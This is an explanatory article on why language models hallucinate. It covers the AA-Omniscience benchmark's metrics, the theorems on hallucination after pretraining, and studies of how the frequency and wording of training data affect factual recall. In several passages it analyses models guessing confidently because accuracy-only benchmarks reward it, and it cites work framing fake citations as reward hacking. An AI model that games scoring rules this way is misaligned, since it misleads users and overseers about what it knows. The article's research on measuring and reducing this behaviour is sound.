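# Factual Data and Interpretability as Remedies for Inaccurate Language-Model Outputs

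## What counts as an inaccurate output, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its output is usually fluent whether or not it is true, so a wrong date or an invented court case reads just like a correct date or a real case. Researchers call a model's plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or if the source given to the model does not support it.

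People who want fewer hallucinations often propose one of two remedies. The first is factual data, which means training the model on cleaner and richer text or giving it a trusted document along with the question. The second is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in the hope that someone who can see how a false statement arises can also flag it, correct it or trace it to its origin. How much either remedy can help depends on the kind of error and on how one counts errors.

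### From training text to an answer

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. After each wrong prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more probable. After training on enough sentences about Australia, the model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is", and in that sense its weights store the fact. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Some facts appear in the training text thousands of times, while a fact that appears exactly once is called a singleton fact.

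Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples or with rewards for good replies, to shape how it answers. Fine-tuning strongly influences whether a model that lacks a fact guesses or abstains, meaning it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". To abstain sensibly, a model needs good calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

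A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still receive new information through its input. Retrieval means fetching documents or data and adding them to that input before or while the model answers. Grounding means linking the answer to such a source, so that a reader can check the answer against it.

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this name is familiar". Researchers can find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that detects a single property from the activations. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations on a thousand true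 and a thousand false sentences and train a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or at least about something that goes along with truth in those sentences. Steering means adding or suppressing a pattern in the activations while the model runs, which changes the output.

### Five kinds of error

False sentences that look alike can have different causes. The simplest is that the model never learned a fact, because the training text lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case about a 79-acre farm. The farm was in Faulkner County, and the wrong answer in the example is "Polk County". A model without the fact might produce that answer because Polk is also an Arkansas county and fits the sentence equally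 well. More data could fill this gap if someone thought to include the case. Inspecting the model's internals cannot supply the fact, but it might reveal that the fact is missing, which would make it possible for the model to abstain.

A model can also learn a fact wrongly. The training text may repeat a popular myth, or the weights may blend two people with similar names. Better data is the natural remedy for myths. Probes look less promising for them, because a falsehood that the training text consistently presents as true may well produce the same activations as a truth. Interpretability could still help if researchers could trace the answer to the training documents it came from.

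Other facts were true at training time but have since gone out of date. A model's activations cannot contain information about an election held after training ended. New data can supply that information, and retrieval provides it far sooner than another round of pretraining.

The fourth kind is a misread source, where the correct fact was in the model's input but the answer was still wrong. The news site The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes several cases that the New York Times collected from the generated answers in Google's search results. In one, the system found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but said there was no record of his induction. In another, it found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but said the river west of the town was the Neuse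 River, when the page said it was the Little River. Adding facts does not help with errors like these, but examining the model's internals might, for instance by showing whether the answer drew on the page or on parametric knowledge. In a more mixed case, the answer said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, but its three source pages contradicted one another, so better curated sources would probably have prevented the error.

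The last category is reasoning errors, in which the model has every fact it needs but combines them incorrectly. For example, it might subtract a birth year from a death year and get the wrong age. More facts would not help here either, but someone who could follow the computation step by step might find where it went wrong.

An answer can also be true without being supported by the pages it links to, which complicates any count of hallucinations. For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches, once with Gemini 2 generating the answers and once with Gemini 3. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that their linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Whether the answers improved therefore depends on whether a test measures truth or grounding. Both results are somewhat uncertain,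 because Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model and a Google spokesperson objected that the question set, SimpleQA, contains wrong information.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience is a test of parametric knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources and revised the vague ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also filtered the questions for difficulty based on leading models' answers, so models make many more errors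 on this test than they would on everyday questions.

The model gets no documents or search tool, so the test covers errors from facts it never learned, learned wrongly, or learned in a version now out of date. Outdated facts must account for few of these errors, because fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025. The test excludes errors from misreading sources and rarely involves reasoning slips. The model is told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

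A second model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the exact value is uncertain without a reliable table counts as not attempted. A reply that expresses ignorance and then mentions the right name among other candidates also counts as not attempted. Numbers must match to the last significant figure, but one worked example in the grader's instructions accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73.

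Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partly correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 (every answer wrong) to 100 (every answer right). A score of 0 means there were as many right answers as wrong ones.

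The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the correct answers. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, gives the formula as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures are inconsistent with that formula, because correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions.

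Guessing can raise a model's accuracy while worsening its hallucination rate and net score. For example, if a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly and abstains on 40, its accuracy is 50%, its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%, and its net score is 40. If it instead guesses on those 40 questions and gets 5 right, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its net score drops to 10. A test that reported only accuracy would rank the guessing model higher, which is part of why Artificial Analysis introduced a penalty.

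The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score. Under the net score, a model with probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering is worthwhile whenever q is above one half. This threshold suits a user for whom one wrong answer undoes one right one. If a wrong answer lost k points instead of one, the threshold would be k/(1 + k). A pharmacist for whom one wrong answer undoes nine right ones would want the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%.

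Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which drops the questions most models had come to answer correctly. The new version has 3,000 questions, and each model is tested on each once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A tenth of the original questions had been public from the start, so developers could have trained on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports little sign of this, since scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models and differed by 0.2 points on average.

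### A worked case, and what the rate conceals

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the standings of 1 November 2026 on that page, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c and i are the percentages of all questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, then c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c). Combining these gives 1.11c = 65, so c is about 59 and i about 5. The remaining 37% or so got no answer, assuming no answers were partly correct. The first two figures don't depend on that assumption, and the error it introduces in the third is probably small. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the share of questions attempted along with accuracy and hallucination rate on the original test, and these three figures imply that only about 2% of the answers were partly correct.

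The same arithmetic works for other models. In the table below, a tilde marks a derived figure. The last column gives the share of wrong answers among answers that were right or wrong, which is closer to what a user sees in practice.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | ~22% | 26% | ~−6 | ~58% |
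| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54% | ~40% | 88% | 13 | ~43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | ~24% | 73% | ~43 | ~26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | ~22% | ~69% | 46 | ~24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ~59% | ~5% | 11% | 54 | ~7% |

On the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of all questions, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%. The rates differ because they cover only the questions each model could not answer. Haiku had many more of these and guessed on a quarter of them, while Fable 5.1 had few and guessed on most. Haiku's lower rate does not make it a much safer source, since more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

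The net score doesn't settle which model is best either. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but scores eight points lower because it also gives over four times as many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues mention a penalty of half a point per wrong answer as a possible revision. With that penalty, the two models would score about the same, with Fable 5.1 at 57 and Carbon at 56. Artificial Analysis itself uses accuracy and the complement of the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall Intelligence Index, instead of the net score, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

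### More knowledge or more abstention

Gemini 3 Pro topped the table in November 2025 with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes that lead mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points above that of the previous most accurate model, xAI's Grok 4. Carbon's net score a year later is 41 points higher. Only about 5 of those points come from more correct answers, and the other 36 come from fewer wrong ones. Most of the difference is due to abstention, since Carbon left about 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with some 6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

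The comparison is loose because the two models took different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1, so Carbon's gain in knowledge is probably larger than 5 points. It is hard to say how much larger. Fable 5.1's accuracy barely changed between the two versions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro can be compared more directly, because both took the original test. The newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, which puts it near 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven points in net score, which puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33. These figures imply an accuracy of about 55%, hardly more than Gemini 3 Pro's. The gain of about 20 points in net score therefore came almost entirely from fewer wrong guesses.

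OpenAI's models show a similar change. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy, even though a model that abstains more normally gives up some lucky guesses and some answers it would have got right. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, by contrast, the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the two changes offset each other, leaving the net score unchanged.

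On version 1.1, Carbon scores 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon, a related model that Google released shortly before Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below 50%. The November standings do not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

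The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nonetheless described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because of its net score. The article also reports Google's claim that Carbon makes fewer unsupported statements than Argon. This can be true even though Argon has a lower rate on AA-Omniscience, because Google is referring to unsupported statements in the model's responses, while Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers to short factual questions that the model answers without any source to consult.

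The three measures also relate differently to model size. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models clearly tended to be more accurate, but did not find that they reliably had lower hallucination rates. Size alone also predicted the net score poorly. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger variants of Kimi K2 on net score because its hallucination rate was only 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Rankings also varied by subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the natural sciences.

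A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much if it abstains on nearly every question it would get wrong. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have placed it fourth in the 2025 field of 36 models.

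## Why error-free training data would still leave errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model fitted well to error-free text should still produce certain errors after pretraining. They also argue that later training leaves many of those errors in place because most tests reward guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem and add experiments on recent models.

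### Turning a language model into a classifier

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. A model that wrote only valid statements would have to give invalid ones almost no probability, so you could use its probabilities to tell valid statements from invalid ones. If the probabilities don't separate the two, some of the model's output must be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues formalize this with a finite set of plausible texts, such as all well-formed claims about people's birthdays. They divide it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that assigns zero probability to errors. Pretraining produces the model's distribution, p̂, which approximates p. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

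"Is-It-Valid" is a labelling task built from the same texts. Half of its items come from p and should be labelled "valid". The other half come from E, with every error equally likely, and should be labelled "error". A language model can do this task without extra training by labelling a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its output evenly over E. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of items this rule gets wrong; random guessing would give 0.5.

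For any model, the theorem gives

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the model gives a probability above the threshold. It measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's output falls in A and how often the training text does. When both corrections are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

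The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because the task spreads half its weight evenly over E. The model gives the same error a probability of more than 1/|E|, all of which counts toward err. Errors above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to err as to the misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid texts that the model rates too low. Twice their weight equals the share of the training text that falls below the threshold. The share of the model's output that falls there differs from this by at most δ. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, because there are only |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, and adding them to the errors above the threshold gives the bound.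 The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its producing one word at a time.

### One right date and 364 wrong ones

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

For example, suppose the training text omits one person's birthday and the model must name a date. V then contains one date and E contains 364. With no other information, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore labels every date an error, which is correct for the items from E and wrong for those from p, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the true rate is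 364/365, also 99.7%.

A model that has memorised the date labels everything correctly, so the bound allows it to make no errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" also makes no errors, although it misclassifies as many dates as the model that guesses. It always gives a reply that the training text rarely or never gives to this question, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound still holds. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala raises this case as the obvious objection to the theorem before turning to the correction terms.

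### From missing facts to singleton facts

Nobody can count the birthdays that a training text omits, but their share can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The proportion of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next draw will be something new. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, the next mention has roughly a one-in-five chance of concerning someone who has not yet appeared.

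Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first connected this estimate to hallucination. The 2025 paper extends their result to models that answer questions and may abstain. It covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose correct answers are random and independent of one another, so that no pattern helps. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples satisfies

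err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound is weaker for small samples. With a million training examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 percentage points, so the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, it guarantees at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to sr, or about 20.1% in the larger case, so the estimate is tight when there is enough data.

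The model that Kalai and colleagues construct to show the estimate is tight memorises every fact it has seen, even those it has seen only once (singletons). Its errors all concern people it has never encountered, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. The result therefore does not imply that models get singleton facts wrong. A real network may also fail to retain a fact after one mention, which would add further errors.

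The same construction shows why adding "I don't know" to clean training text would not help much. If the training text gives that reply to 30% of the questions about a given birthday, a calibrated model also abstains 30% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It has learned how often writers abstain, which has little to do with what the model itself knows. Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that error-free data with abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

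A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy, because a poor model can misclassify facts that appear many times in its training data. Most country capitals appear very often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear in many places, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is another example. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably because models process words in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

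### Why δ tends to be small after pretraining

The bound would be toothless if pretrained models had a large δ. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they should not. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose someone multiplies the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss changes by

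log(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(A)) − p(A) · log s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

This requirement is weak, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero but contain no information about which texts are true. A weather forecaster who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated in much the same sense.

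Some evidence suggests that real pretrained models are calibrated. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence closely matches its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the match is worse after reinforcement learning. The plots don't measure δ, but they support the claim that calibration comes from pretraining and that later training can remove it.

### Why later training doesn't remove the errors

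Fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve calibration in this sense, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished model. Vempala says that post-training could in principle eliminate errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for the errors that remain. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing a person's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

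A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four other common benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. Kalai and colleagues asked both models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without any scoring rule and then after telling them that only correct answers earn credit.

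| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The instruction reverses the order, which shows that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini but had been abstaining on some of them.

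### Stating the confidence threshold

Taking points off for wrong answers is an old idea, and AA-Omniscience already does it. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with those benchmarks.

A question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the chance of being right, q, is greater than t. The table gives the expected score from answering, q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t), at four levels of confidence.

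| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Setting t = 0.5 gives the net score that AA-Omniscience uses. If a test doesn't state the threshold, no imperfect model is best in general, because a model that rarely answers when unsure does well under a harsh penalty, while one that answers more often does well under a mild penalty. If the question states the threshold, a single model can adapt to it and be best at every setting.

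Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods look worth adopting. They used a simple consistency check, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. When the question set t = 0, abstaining made no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, t = 0 stated | Score, t = 0.5 stated |
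|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, although it also reduces wrong answers. When the question states the rule, the check helps in every case. Stating the rule also helps by itself. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it knew about a penalty of 1, but would have scored only 0.05 under the same penalty if it hadn't known.

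The models still adapted poorly to high penalties. They abstained more as t rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is evidently not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, so a model that behaves well under explicit rules may still guess in everyday use.

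### Tests of the singleton prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between hallucination and singletons, which they call monofacts. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated to set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. As that rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

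A slope of one half instead of one is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied a lot with the type of model and data, so their results support the direction of the prediction more than its size.

They also tested the miscalibration term by making models overconfident about some facts while holding the singleton rate fixed. When they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. So miscalibration can lower the error rate, as the bound allows, but not every kind does. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably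 Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests, so the test was not fully independent.

The assumption that facts have no pattern fits birthdays better than chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For every error a model makes on this frontier, the expected number of true discoveries is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). That is one discovery per error if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one per nine errors if every candidate has a 10% chance.

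Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose materials with given properties, and tested them on formulas that first appeared in a database after the training data ended. As the singleton rate rose, both models found more of these formulas, and gpt-oss-20b produced more correct answers and more hallucinations on unseen materials from the same period as the training data. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the gain in discoveries disappeared, which supports the role of calibration in the theory.

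"Singleton" had a looser meaning here, referring to a combination of chemical elements that appears once rather than to a single statement. Even so, the result suggests a drawback to removing rare facts from training data, because a model that stops going beyond what it has read also stops proposing new things that are true. Neither group of researchers measured the singleton rate of a real pretraining text, so the figure of 20% errors for 20% singletons is still a prediction at the scale of pretraining.

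### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues limit the claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any fine-tuning, though the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests a broader claim. Their counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that finished models can go a long way toward abstaining instead of hallucinating.

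Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under assumptions close to those of the earlier paper, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate. A larger training text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Their framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it almost rules out the kind of discovery that Uzunoglu and colleagues observed. Where its assumptions hold, a model can avoid errors only by repeating what it has read or by abstaining.

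*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract version of the problem, in which a program sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings from it. For any error rate above zero, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which no program can achieve a lower rate, no matter how narrow a range of strings it produces. These collections are worst cases, so they reveal little about how often a chatbot must be wrong.

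Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, an accuracy test still rewards a guess. Looking things up also wouldn't necessarily help with a miscalculation such as the letter count. Some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring can work only if a model has some access to its own uncertainty. On this view, hallucination comes from the architecture, and incentives can change a model's behaviour without connecting its statements to facts.

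The SimpleQA results partly address the criticism. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, its abstention rate was about 62 percentage points higher than when it had to guess. Its rate of correct answers fell by only 6 points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by 56. So roughly 9% of the withheld guesses would have been right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave. The model clearly had some information about which answers to trust, though more than half of those it gave were still wrong. The critics are right that abstaining adds no knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it does.

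*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower point, which is meant to complement the theory. The 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination, but it doesn't separate them experimentally. The 2026 experiment on GPT-5-mini partly separates them. With the model's weights unchanged, a change in the stated scoring rule raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%.

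That result shows how incentives affect models when they answer, but not that years of accuracy-based testing taught them to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this, because it varied the reward for "I don't know" during training and found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers. Several leading models' hallucination rates also fell after AA-Omniscience introduced its penalty in November 2025, which fits the incentive explanation, but developers changed much else about those models in the same period.

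## Choosing and rewriting the text a model is pretrained on

The theorem in the previous section assumes error-free training text. Real training text comes mostly from the web, and developers curate it before training. They can filter out pages that look worthless, show the model a trusted source such as Wikipedia more often, remove duplicates, or have another model restate facts in new words. The first three methods change which facts appear in the text and how often, while restating changes how the facts are worded, which matters a great deal.

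### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, because when they checked documents for 300 questions by hand, only a third contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

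People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

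Kandpal and colleagues argue that collecting more web text would not help much with rare facts, because facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in others too. Larger models did better on these facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

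### One wording or many

A model can also have trouble retrieving a fact that appears often in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

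| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Enlarging the model and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not help.

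Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 and went to MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only a name. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, a probe could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

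Giving some people several varied biographies also improved answers about people with only one, so a model can learn to associate facts with names more generally. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with single biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should restate rare but important facts during pretraining, because fine-tuning often comes too late. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as necessary for a model to do more than recite.

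Commercial models show a similar gap between storing facts and retrieving them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counts a fact as known if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it. Two of these questions run in reverse, for example from a concert venue to the band that first played there.

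GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

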